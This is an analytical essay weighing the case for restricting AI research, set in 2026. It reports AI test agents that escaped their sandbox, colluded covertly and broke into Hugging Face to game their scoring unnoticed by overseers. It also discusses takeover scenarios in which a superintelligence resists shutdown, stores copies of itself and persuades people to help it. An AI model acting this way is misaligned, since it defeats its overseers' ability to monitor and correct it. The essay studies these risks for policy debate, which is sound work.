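An agency with honest officials and well-designed powers would still be a waste of effort if AI posed no serious danger. People who want research restricted usually rest their case on three claims:

- AI may soon be able to cause a catastrophe.
- Developers cannot reliably control the systems they build.
- The gap between what AI can do and what people can control is widening, because AI is taking over AI research.

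Someone could agree that developers lack reliable control over AI systems and still doubt that a catastrophe is near, so each claim needs its own evidence. Even if all the claims are true, a restriction is justified only if it reduces the danger without doing too much harm in other ways.

### How AI could cause a catastrophe

According to Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, people who think AI could cause human extinction usually have one of two routes in mind. One is accident or misuse, mainly involving weapons. In an experiment the paper cites, researchers used an AI system built to design medicines to generate thousands of potential chemical weapons. This route requires only a capable tool and someone who wants to do harm, not superintelligence.

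The other route is loss of control. The argument is that people find it hard to specify exactly what they want, as King Midas discovered when he wished for everything he touched to turn to gold. Whatever goal a system ends up with, staying in operation and acquiring resources will help it achieve that goal. If the system can also improve itself, it may quickly become much more capable than people. By the time its makers notice that it is not doing what they meant and try to correct it, it has both a reason to resist and the ability to succeed.

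In a less dramatic scenario, the danger grows gradually. David Krueger, who runs a non-profit called Evitable, told the Los Angeles Times (*Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?*, 2026) that people increasingly delegate decisions to AI, including whom to kill in a war. An agent pursuing a goal somebody gave it can still take dangerous or illegal steps, and the more responsibilities it has, the more harm it could do.

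Estimates of the risk of catastrophe also depend heavily on how catastrophe is defined, since it can include events far less severe than extinction. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study in which 272 experts answered questions over several rounds and could revise their answers. They thought 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had more than a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe between 2025 and 2030 if things went on as usual. But the study's examples of a catastrophe were more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, and a single very destructive hurricane can cause losses that large.

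If those 18 risks were independent and each had exactly a 10 per cent chance, the probability of at least one catastrophe in five years would be 1 − 0.9^18, or about 85 per cent. The risks are not independent, since one cyberattack could count under several headings, so the experts' answers do not imply a figure that high. Still, many experts accept that AI may soon cause a catastrophe by this definition. That is a reason for security rules and audits, but it is little evidence about whether people will permanently lose control of AI.

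### What AI researchers expect

Individual researchers have given high estimates of the chance of extinction, but for different periods and under different assumptions. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, put it above 10 per cent within the next decade. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70 per cent within three years if there was no regulation or coordinated slowdown. The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman (2026) records both figures in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Geoffrey Irving (2026), who used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the chance that everyone dies at about 50 per cent. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* reports that Neel Nanda of DeepMind gives a figure of at least 10 per cent, which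 he calls "ridiculously high".

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks, said that 10 per cent within a decade seemed "not an unreasonable estimate", but also that "nobody knows how to estimate it", according to IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. The people who give these figures are also not a random sample. Irving and Nanda are among twelve current and former laboratory staff whom Palisade Research, a non-profit, interviewed. Palisade approached people through its own contacts and acknowledges that safety teams are over-represented, according to a Czech report, SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*.

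A survey published in September 2026 had a much wider reach. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* is the fourth in a series that began in 2016, run by AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace. The researchers answered in December 2024, before any of the events of 2026. According to Portfolio's Hungarian report *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses of people who had published in 2023 at one of six leading conferences and journals. It received 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10 per cent, and analysed 1,580 after removing people invited by mistake.

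In its best-known question, AI Impacts asked for the probability that future advances in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". That wording includes a future in which everyone survives but people have permanently lost any say over what happens, and it sets no time limit. The mean answer was 18.3 per cent and the median 10 per cent. AI Impacts also asked two variants of the question. Of the 1,489 respondents to all three versions combined, 51 per cent gave a probability of at least 10 per cent, and 26 per cent gave at least 25 per cent.

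The tenth of invited researchers who replied may not resemble the rest. The 51 per cent amounts to about 760 people, less than 4 per cent of everyone AI Impacts wrote to. The survey therefore shows that hundreds of publishing researchers think the danger is substantial, but whether it supports the claim that half the field agrees depends on why the others did not reply. Self-selection can have a very large effect. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the typical audience member gave a figure of around 50 per cent in answer to a similar question, compared with a median of 5 per cent among researchers in 2023, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

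It is hard to know which way non-response biased the AI Impacts survey. Worried researchers may have been more likely to respond because the organisation is known for its interest in extinction. But *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys of this kind may include too many researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. The survey probably also under-represents staff at frontier companies, since those companies now publish less at the conferences AI Impacts sampled from.

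Wording is a smaller problem for the extinction question than for some others. AI Impacts' *FAQ* reports that respondents in 2023 answered several versions, and the median was 5 per cent for all but one, where it was 10 per cent. But the same researchers were very inconsistent about dates. Asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, they gave a median date of 2042 for a 50 per cent chance. Asked when every occupation would be fully automatable, they gave 2098. Publishing papers on machine learning does not make anyone good at predicting the future of civilisation, and forecasts that move by 56 years when the question changes from tasks to jobs are not precise.

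The rise since 2023 is also smaller than it looks. The median doubled, from 5 to 10 per cent, but the average rose only from 16.2 to 18.3 per cent. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so a small shift in opinion can move the median from one round number to the next.

Researchers also disagree widely. A quarter of them put the probability at 1 per cent or less, and a quarter put it at 25 per cent or more. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, concludes that the field "can't agree on anything". Mechanize, an AI company whose founders reject the case for doom, sponsored his post, but readers can check the quartiles. He is right that outsiders have no consensus to defer to, but that doesn't justify ignoring the danger. Someone who doesn't know which of these experts to believe should not settle on a figure near zero.

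Opponents and supporters of restriction can both find some support in the researchers' views on policy. Seventy-two per cent wanted more safety research, or much more. But when AI Impacts asked what global pace of development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34 per cent chose a faster pace, 29 per cent the current one and 34 per cent a slower one. Support for a much slower pace rose from 5 to 9 per cent. If the same people answered both questions, at least 35 per cent must have wanted more safety research without wanting AI to slow down. A government can fund safety research without restricting anyone's work, so wanting more of it does not imply support for a pause. Even the researchers who preferred a slower pace did not say that a law should impose it.

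A newer but small poll suggests more support for slowing AI development. The news site Cybernews questioned 103 AI researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026, and nearly 40 per cent wanted development of the most advanced systems slowed, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian report. Even if the sample were random, the margin of error would be almost ten points either way. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, writes that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping. This may be the same poll with those who wanted to stop included, in which case it adds no separate evidence.

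Most AI researchers worry more about other dangers than about extinction. In the AI Impacts survey, 83 per cent thought the use of AI to spread false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46 per cent for powerful AI with badly set goals. Portfolio mentions a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3 per cent named existential risk as their main concern in answer to an open-ended question. But a researcher can rank extinction below other worries and still give it a 10 per cent chance.

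### What the Hugging Face attack revealed about control

In 2024 the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* concluded that no existing technique could give quantitative guarantees about the safety of advanced general-purpose AI. Researchers also could not explain in terms people understand how models arrived at their outputs. At the time this mostly described what engineers could not prove, and a system can behave well for years even if nobody can guarantee that it will.

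In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped their isolated environment during a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI invited two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and around 700 of them had taken part in the attack. SMARTmania reports that they seem to have done it mainly to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat. The OpenAI researchers running the test did not know what was happening, according to Insider.gr's Greek summary of a Bloomberg article. Other developers soon disclosed similar incidents.

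This is strong evidence that developers do not reliably control their agents. OpenAI set its agents a task and a boundary, and hundreds of them crossed the boundary to do better on the task. No outsider had hijacked them, and nobody at the company had asked them to attack anyone. OpenAI also failed to supervise the agents well enough to notice what they were doing, so it could not stop them. Other developers had comparable incidents, so carelessness at OpenAI can't be the whole explanation.

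The attack is much weaker evidence that AI could cause extinction. The agents were apparently trying to get a good score, and nothing in the reported findings suggests a lasting plan to gain power or hurt people. Because they were taking a test of hacking skill, they were better equipped for a break-in, and more likely to attempt one, than an agent answering email. Breaking into one company is also much easier than defeating every attempt to shut a system down.

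An attack like this is strong evidence that developers lack reliable control, because it would be much less probable if they had it. It is weaker evidence that AI will eventually kill everyone, because early systems might misbehave whether or not that happens. If the attack were 1.5 times as probable if AI will kill everyone as if it won't, an invented figure, someone who had put the chance of extinction at 10 per cent before July should have raised it to about 14 per cent. People who treated the attack as proof of the whole argument raised their estimates much too far, but those who dismissed it as a software bug were also wrong.

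### Is AI speeding up its own development?

If AI takes over the research that makes AI better, AI could improve faster than people can make it safe. Amodei gave this acceleration as one of his two reasons for wanting to slow down. But in September 2026, the same month as his essay, Anthropic reported that it had found no sustained doubling of its research pace due to AI. The company measured this itself and has a stake in the result, so the finding deserves some skepticism, but a more dramatic speedup would have better supported Anthropic's argument.

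Models write most of the code at the major AI companies, yet they have not doubled the pace of research. This is possible because writing code is only part of the work. Suppose researchers spend 40 per cent of their time writing code, and AI makes this part ten times faster. A project that took 100 days now takes 64, with 60 for everything else and 4 for the code, so it goes only about 1.6 times as fast. Even if the code took no time at all, the project would still need 60 days. Waiting for experiments to run, or deciding which ones are worth running, may still hold research back.

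Cunningham and others argued in a paper the same month that the feedback loops in AI development were not yet strong enough to sustain themselves. In such a loop, an improvement in AI speeds up research, which brings a further improvement, and so on. If each improvement leads to another half as large, the total is 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, which approaches 2, so the loop roughly doubles the original gain before dying out. If each leads to another nine-tenths as large, the total approaches 10. The loop sustains itself only if each improvement leads to another at least as large.

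The model is crude, since real research gets harder as the easy ideas run out and every step takes time. But it shows that a loop that has not yet crossed the threshold can still become much more powerful. Moving from a half to nine-tenths would multiply the total gain by five. Progress can also be very fast without any self-sustaining loop if companies keep adding money and computer chips. A government that waited for proof of a runaway process might have little time left to respond.

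Researchers don't agree about whether recursive self-improvement has started, partly because the term is so broad. In the Cybernews poll, 26 per cent thought the ability already existed, 21 per cent expected it within two years, and 35 per cent thought it would take between three and 25 years. Almost two-thirds found it at least somewhat plausible that a system with this ability would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. Yet nearly half expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run.

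The other half of the claim is that control is falling behind. AI also helps with safety work, by writing tests or searching for flaws. If it speeds up safety and capabilities research equally, the gap between them need not widen. The figures on research pace do not measure that gap, so this is the least supported of the three claims. The case for pacing does not depend entirely on this claim, because even a constant gap could be too large once the models are powerful enough.

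### Could people step in before it was too late?

Many sceptics accept that AI could in principle be dangerous but think that people would stop it. Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct two explicit arguments for this view from newspaper interviews and opinion pieces, so the critics they mention might not endorse every step. One of the paper's writers works for the Future of Life Institute, which is a reason to check that the paper presents the sceptics' best case.

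The argument from human frailty is that AI threatens our existence only in combination with human failings such as recklessness, ignorance or malice, so reducing those failings would reduce the danger. On this view, there are good reasons to reduce them anyway, so society has little need to spend much on studying superintelligence or an AI takeover.

Swoboda and colleagues reply that the opening premise may be false, because researchers working separately could each behave sensibly and still produce results that are dangerous in combination. A defender could answer that failing to coordinate is a human failing too, but if every technological disaster is by definition the result of human failings, the premise no longer helps anyone decide what to do. The paper adds that people may need to study the extreme scenarios to learn which failings matter, and that some of our limitations may be impossible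 to overcome.

The sceptics have a point about the Hugging Face attack, since the investigations found gaps in OpenAI's testing procedures as well as misbehaving agents. But their argument is about how to spend research money and gives no reason to oppose restrictions. If the danger comes from careless people in a hurry, an obvious remedy is to require them to slow down and submit to audits.

The checkpoint argument is that humanity would have to pass several decision points before a superintelligence could destroy it. People would have to build the system, give up control of the electricity and chips it needs, automate the whole economy so that it can run without human workers, give the system access to weapons, and finally fail to switch it off. Steven Pinker's advice about a malevolent, all-powerful computer was "don't build one." Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, asked in 2016, "Don't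 you think humans would notice this happening?" He has since said that AI could pose an existential risk, mainly through misuse.

Swoboda and colleagues think that the later checkpoints offer little protection. A system that is far better than people at nearly everything could make money on financial markets, persuade people to help it, break into networks and store copies of itself in many places. It would expect someone to try to switch it off and would prepare for that. The July attack gives this reply some support, because the people running the test did not notice in time to prevent the break-in.

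Part of the reply is true by definition, though, since a superintelligence defined as better than people at virtually everything, including planning and persuasion, would be hard to outwit. The definition doesn't settle how much a very clever system could do without factories, power stations and the people who maintain them. Swoboda and colleagues say that it would probably find ways to get resources without human help, but they don't show how. They may therefore underrate the later checkpoints, even though nobody should rely on them.

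They have more hope for the decision whether to build such a system at all. The difficulties here are recognising a dangerous model in advance and getting everyone to hold back. New models have shown abilities their developers didn't expect, and no laboratory joined the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute asked for in 2023. The checkpoint argument is therefore reassuring only if someone can make competing companies hold back, and a sceptic who relies on it has to want that to happen. The Sanders–Casar bill tries to enforce such restraint.

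A related objection is that disaster is unlikely because several things must all go wrong. If there are five and each has an independent 50 per cent chance, the probability of disaster is only about 3 per cent. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, call this objection incorrect because AI is already harmful and will become more dangerous as it improves. That reply hardly addresses the objection. A better answer is that the failures are not independent, since a system able to defeat one safeguard would probably be good at defeating others. If the first failure has a 50 per cent chance and each later one has a 90 per cent chance once the earlier ones have happened, the probability of disaster is about 33 per cent. These figures are invented, but different assumptions about independence may help explain why informed people give estimates as far apart as 1 and 25 per cent.

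### How much evidence is there for the worst case?

Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares are much more certain than the researchers in any of these surveys. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that a superhuman AI made with anything like present methods would have preferences very different from ours and would kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing them. One of their main arguments is an analogy with evolution. Natural selection "trained" our ancestors to survive and reproduce, but nobody could easily have predicted that it would produce creatures who like ice cream. Similarly, they say, nobody can predict what preferences a trained AI will have once it has power.

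Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who founded Mechanize, made the most direct attack on the book in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They say openly that critics accuse their work of endangering the world. They complain that the chapter on why AI would have alien motives consists largely of a dialogue between two imaginary aliens and stories about a made-up company, with almost no research on real models. The book's online appendix does list real cases, such as models that blackmailed people in tests, cheated on programming tasks or produced antisemitic abuse. Barnett and colleagues answer that these behaviours are rare and all recognisably human.

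Barnett and colleagues also say that no test could disprove Yudkowsky and Soares's theory. When a model behaves well, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that its developers trained it to seem friendly, so its good behaviour is little evidence of its motives. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting that a co-worker who brings in home-made cookies plans to poison the office. The cookies are compatible with a murder plot, they argue, but nobody should believe in one without specific evidence.

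Their technical objection is to the evolutionary analogy. Evolution can change only the genome, which holds far less information than the brain and nothing that a creature learns during its lifetime. AI training adjusts every parameter of the network directly. They think training resembles a person's learning more than it resembles evolution, and people often learn the values they are taught. For example, someone raised in a society where everyone condemns lending at interest will very probably condemn it too.

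When the essay appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader argued that the worrying behaviour might not appear until systems are very capable, so its absence in weaker ones proves little. The reader also complained that when researchers produce an example in the laboratory, people dismiss it as artificial. Another thought it didn't matter whether a system's motives are alien or human, because a single superintelligent person with selfish preferences would also be dangerous.

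The critique seriously weakens the book's case for near-certainty that everyone will die. If a theory would have predicted friendly and unfriendly chatbots equally, neither is evidence for it, and analogies alone can't justify such confidence. But showing that a conclusion lacks support only undercuts it, in Bondy's sense of the word. Barnett and colleagues would need positive evidence that training will keep working in much more capable systems. Good behaviour by present models is some evidence of that, but it would be stronger if anyone could look inside a model and confirm why it behaves well.

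The July attack came eight months after the essay, and both sides can cite it as evidence. Barnett and colleagues had named reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing what its developers intended, as one of the most plausible future risks, and the agents were doing roughly that. But Barnett and colleagues had also stressed how rarely anyone catches an AI plotting to kill people. Although the attack was not meant to kill anyone, hundreds of agents secretly cooperated in a crime, which is less reassuring than that remark suggests.

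The most important disagreement is about whether people will get a second chance if they fail to make AI safe. Yudkowsky and Soares think engineers must succeed before AI is powerful enough to kill everyone, because nobody would survive a later failure to try again. Barnett and colleagues see a long continuum between harmless and unstoppable. They place Microsoft near the middle, since nobody could easily shut the company down but it can't take over the world either. They argue that AI systems will also pass through this middle region, where people can find and correct faults as they did with cars and aeroplanes.

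The Hugging Face attack looks like an event from that middle region. The agents were capable enough to do real damage, but people discovered what had happened and could study it. So far that favours Barnett and colleagues. But a continuum gives little protection if more powerful models arrive before engineers can notice, understand and fix the faults in the current ones. Barnett and colleagues' best argument against panic is therefore also a fairly good argument for a waiting period between generations.

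### How likely does a disaster have to be?

One reader of Hanania's post wrote that a 2 per cent chance of extinction and a 17 per cent chance call for very similar policies, because in either case it makes sense to reduce the risk enormously. The reader is right that even a small risk can justify restrictions. In a world of eight billion people, a rule that lowered the probability of extinction by one-tenth of a percentage point would save eight million lives on average. Removing a hundredth of a 10 per cent risk, or a twentieth of a 2 per cent risk, would achieve that reduction.

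This reasoning can justify almost any rule, even one that does nothing, because its defender can simply invent a small reduction in the risk of a large enough disaster. The evidence that developers lack reliable control of their systems is good enough to support outside testing and limits on risky internal use, provided that those measures work. A permanent ban on a whole line of research would give up much more, so its supporters need better evidence. They would have to show that the worst case is likely or that nothing milder would prevent it, and the present evidence doesn't establish either.

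Low forecasts don't show that restrictions are unnecessary. Another of Hanania's readers pointed out that some optimists presumably expect governments to ban or tightly control dangerous AI, and that their optimism depends on it. Their low estimates therefore don't give legislators a reason to do nothing. Williams, by contrast, gave his forecast of 70 per cent on the assumption that nobody would regulate or slow down. To judge a restriction, a government needs the same person's estimates of the chance of disaster with and without it. Surveys that ask only for an overall probability, as AI Impacts did, can't supply them.

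## Would restricting research reduce the danger, and at what cost?

Nobody has reliable estimates of that kind. But someone who accepts that the danger is real can still ask how a restriction would work. People might evade it, or it might move dangerous work to another country. It might also succeed and still cause more deaths than it prevented.

### Why limit research as well as computing power?

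The two main ways to make a model more capable are to train it with more computing power and to find better algorithms, which get more out of the same computing power. A government that caps only computing power leaves developers free to improve their algorithms. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the number of operations needed to train a model to a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year.

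At that rate, a fixed cap would soon become less effective. Suppose governments ban training runs above 10^24 operations. After two years, developers could do with 10^24 operations what takes 9 × 10^24 today. To keep the best permitted model at today's level, governments would have to lower the cap threefold every year, to about 10^22 in a little over four years. Eventually home computers would be powerful enough to be dangerous. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor them, and think it would be wrong to try.

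Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, want a halt that could last for decades. Their November 2025 paper includes a draft agreement under which the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10^24 operations and requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Smaller runs would remain unrestricted, and people could keep using existing models. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations, so the ban would cover training runs of that size. The cap is a tenth of the 10^25 operations at which Anthropic's June 2026 framework would start to regulate developers.

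The draft would also restrict research into:

- training methods that would make general-purpose models much more capable, or much cheaper to train;
- ways to spread training over many small sites, or to evade the caps by other means;
- better AI chips, and better ways to manufacture them.

An international body would decide which of this research may continue under monitoring and which must stop. Governments would then have to prevent people from funding, supervising, teaching or publishing the prohibited research. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, medical diagnosis or self-driving cars, would remain legal as long as it did not advance general abilities. The American proposals of 2026 are much less restrictive.

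Scher and colleagues see three risks in letting research continue. The first is that training efficiency keeps improving threefold each year. The second is a sudden jump in efficiency, which might come without warning. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing power needed for training by a factor of 7.2, nearly two years' progress at the usual rate. The third is that someone gets a quite different approach to AI to work, and that it might need so little computing power that monitoring chips would not help.

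They concede that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea", but think that nothing less would prevent superintelligence. They are probably right that a cap on computing power would not be enough to prevent it for decades. But a government that wants only a few months for testing doesn't need to ban research. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, they improve by about 20 per cent in 60 days and about 30 per cent in 90, which would not make much difference to a waiting period as short as Amodei's.

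### What inspectors could see

Large computing sites are fairly easy to monitor because AI chips are expensive, and developers need thousands of them to train a frontier model. Under the draft agreement, enforcement would go roughly like this:

1. Governments find the existing chips, using sales records, electricity consumption, spies and whistleblowers. They also track new ones. This is feasible because the supply chain is so narrow: Nvidia designs most AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print their finest details.
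2. Owners move the chips to registered sites. Nobody may keep the equivalent of more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, anywhere else.
3. Inspectors watch what the chips are doing. They can use cameras, measure power and network traffic, and rerun some of the declared work to check that the owner described it correctly. Training needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, so slow cables could allow the one and block the other. If inspectors can't tell what the chips are doing, the owner has to switch them off.
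4. If a government suspects a hidden site, it can ask for an inspection. Once the coalition's Executive Council agrees, the host country has 24 hours to let the inspectors in.
5. Coalition members punish violations with diplomatic pressure and sanctions, and can go on to disrupt a dangerous project by other means.

The limit of 16 chips looks sensible at present. Assuming a round figure of 5 × 10^14 useful operations a second per chip, 16 chips would take about two weeks to perform 10^22 operations and four years to perform 10^24. A hidden cluster of that size would therefore not be very useful for building a powerful model unless algorithms improved a lot.

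Inspections of suspected sites are a weaker part of the plan. The Executive Council would have to approve them by consensus, and its first members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection on its own territory. A refusal would alarm the other country, which would also have its own spies, but it would not reveal what was in the building.

Algorithmic work is much harder to detect. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a few people with a new idea and ordinary computers might leave no trace that an inspector could find. They propose interviewing researchers, tracking where they work and placing auditors inside high-risk organisations. They estimate that leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, a manageable number, but about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences and millions more have basic technical knowledge. Inspectors would also check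 that medium-sized training runs used only approved methods, since an unfamiliar algorithm would suggest banned research. These checks would not catch anyone who kept a new algorithm to themselves.

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) rates how ready the technology is for each measure. (Peter Barnett is not the Barnett who co-founded Mechanize.) It gives a high rating to tracking chip shipments and inspecting data centres, and a low one to chips that report their own location or enforce rules automatically, meaning that no working prototype exists. It rates tracking key researchers high and monitoring their computers medium. Governments have long been able to track scientists, but the ratings cover only the technology, not whether governments should use it. The paper acknowledges that its measures would greatly expand government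 authority over AI. It comes from the same institute as the draft agreement, so it is not an independent check on whether the agreement would work.

Verification has also become harder since 2025. Scher and colleagues say detecting the training of a new model is much easier than making sure an existing one is not doing dangerous research. In August 2025, they thought existing models were not obviously good enough at research for this to matter much. A year later, models were writing most of the code at the major AI companies.

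Amodei's waiting period depends on solving this harder problem. Evaluators with access to a company's records could probably solve it within that company, particularly if employees were free to report violations. It is hard to imagine the United States and China giving each other's inspectors the same access.

### Would China get ahead?

The most common objection to restricting research is that rivals would carry on. According to Mint, even if a pause were feasible, it would be unlikely to last, because the United States and China are each desperate not to fall behind.

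President Trump made a version of this argument the day after Amodei's September essay. *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) reports that he accepted the need for some regulation but blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces". He wanted America to keep its lead because "whoever wins AI wins". A day later he called the concerns a hoax during a phone call with Jensen Huang, then head of Nvidia, who also thinks people exaggerate the risks. The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* describes the call and a reply from David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser. Sacks suspected regulatory capture, but also argued that a company frightened by its own unreleased model can slow down without anyone's permission. He is right about that, and Anthropic later delayed its next model. But a company can't slow its competitors by itself, and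 their models may be just as dangerous.

China's government was no keener on a slowdown. Its foreign ministry said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global governance of AI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China’s AI development* (2026). The ministry also called for development to be "open and inclusive", according to NDTV Profit's *China Differs On Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call*. In his essay calling for a slowdown, Amodei had asked for both Chinese cooperation and continued limits on the chips China can buy. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told the Los Angeles Times that from Beijing's point of view the obvious question is what cooperation would look like on those terms. A Chinese official who read the essay could reasonably conclude that cooperating would mean slowing down and staying behind.

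*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets out the case for racing before arguing against it. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI at least as good as the best people at every kind of thinking. Supporters of a race believe that AGI is feasible soon, that whoever controls it first could dominate everyone else, that it matters greatly who that is, and that somebody else is racing or soon will be. On these assumptions, countries face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does best by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced.

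Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this leaves out the danger to the winner. Racing makes an accident more likely, and a country that expects its rival to gain total dominance has a reason to attack first. The table shows one country's payoffs. The first number in each cell is Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's figure for the standard race argument. The second subtracts 1.5 for each country that races, an invented allowance for the extra risk of catastrophe. They meant their numbers to show only an order of preference, so the subtraction is only an illustration.

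| | The other country holds back | The other country races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3, then 3 | 0, then −1.5 |
| Race | 4, then 2.5 | 2, then −1 |

After the subtraction, a country does better to hold back if its rival holds back (3 against 2.5), and better to race if its rival races (−1 against −1.5). Each side's choice now depends on what it expects the other to do, so inspections could be enough to change both countries' behaviour. In the original game, inspections would help only if somebody punished cheating. Subtracting less than 1 would leave the game a prisoner's dilemma, so the outcome depends heavily on how dangerous each government thinks racing is. Trump said the warnings were about "things that won't happen", so he would presumably put the amount to subtract near zero.

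What America would lose by pausing also depends on the size of its lead, and the estimates are hard to reconcile. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, says that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine per cent to two in thirteen months. By September 2026, Chinese models were as capable as American ones by some measures and often cheaper, according to the Los Angeles Times. Yet in November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said China was "probably many years behind", in a passage about chips in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

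Some of this disagreement comes from measuring different things, since a country can be years behind in chips and only months behind in models. One possible reason for the smaller gap in models is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a better one. In September, American security agencies accused Chinese developers of extracting capabilities from Claude and GPT in this way, and China's commerce ministry called the claims groundless. If the agencies are right, Chinese progress depends partly on American progress, and a pause in the United States would also slow China a little.

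If America's lead is still about six months, a single 90-day wait could use up at most half of it. The actual loss would be smaller, because the company's other research would continue. But if developers produced two generations a year and each wait set them back the full 90 days, America could lose its whole lead within a year. A two-year halt would also lose the lead, since it would last four times as long.

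Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, argues that such short leads are not worth sacrificing safety for, because rivals soon catch up. But if rivals catch up within months, a country that slows down alone will lose its lead just as quickly, which supports his opponents' case. He also argues that good regulation can speed up innovation, as he thinks environmental standards did for electric cars. That may be true of audits and clear liability rules, but it can't be true of a ban on training larger models, which is meant to slow developers down.

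Open-weight models create a similar problem even without a foreign government. Once a developer has published a model's weights, nobody can take them back. If open-weight models were, hypothetically, a year behind the frontier, a restriction that exempted them could keep a dangerous ability out of general use for about a year at most. People already have copies of DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, two open-weight models above the draft agreement's training cap.

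The United States and China have at least begun to talk. Berkowitz reported in late September that a new dialogue would meet by November (*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). China described it as an important pathway for advancing AI (*China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI*, The Express Tribune, 2026). Before the November summit, Treasury Secretary Bessent said the talks would cover ways to test advanced models, human control, and a direct channel for reporting serious incidents (*Trump's Treasury Secretary*, Mint). Scher and colleagues would start with confidence-building measures of roughly this kind before moving on to bans.

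After the summit, Bessent said Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this. According to *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026), Trump said both leaders wanted "moderate regulations", but not rules that would destroy trillions of dollars of value. Days earlier, his Commerce Department had tightened limits on China's access to chips. Nothing the two governments have announced would slow research in either country, but the objection that China would never discuss AI safety is no longer credible.

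### Less careful hands

A restriction could also increase the danger if the work moved to people who take fewer precautions. Suppose their work is three times as dangerous as the same amount of work by present developers. If a fifth of frontier work moved to them and the rest stopped, the danger would fall to 60 per cent of its original level. If half moved, the danger would rise to 150 per cent. On this assumption, the restriction reduces the danger only if less than a third of the work moves.

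Work that depends on thousands of chips can't easily move to a country that has none. Under the draft agreement, only members could buy chips, which would give other countries a reason to join. But researchers can move, or keep working at home in secret. Scher and colleagues suggest paying them to do something else, and mention a centre founded in 1994 that kept former Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful jobs. This is probably better than relying on threats, since AI researchers can earn very high salaries elsewhere.

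Restrictions could instead give too much power to the people who run them. The draft would concentrate AI chips in monitored sites, let officials track researchers, and give most of the control to two governments, one of which is a dictatorship. Countries outside the Executive Council would have little say over rules that bound their own universities.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge this danger but think the present course is worse. They argue that if a private company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, one to ten people might control the most powerful technology in the world. They would limit abuses of the agreement by defining officials' powers narrowly, requiring transparency and sharing control among several countries.

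Their comparison is persuasive to someone who expects superintelligence soon. To someone who thinks it is decades away or impossible, the agreement would certainly concentrate power in order to prevent a concentration that is only speculative. The objection is also weaker against modest rules. A 90-day wait requires an official with the power to extend it, but it doesn't require anyone to supervise every large computer in the world.

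### Can a government forbid an idea?

The objection that restrictions limit freedom of inquiry is strongest against the ban on publishing and teaching. Scher and colleagues point to precedents in American law. Since 1946, information about making nuclear weapons has been secret by default, even if a private citizen works it out alone. A 1951 law lets officials stop inventors from disclosing or even using their own inventions. Scientists have sometimes accepted limits voluntarily, as geneticists did in 1975.

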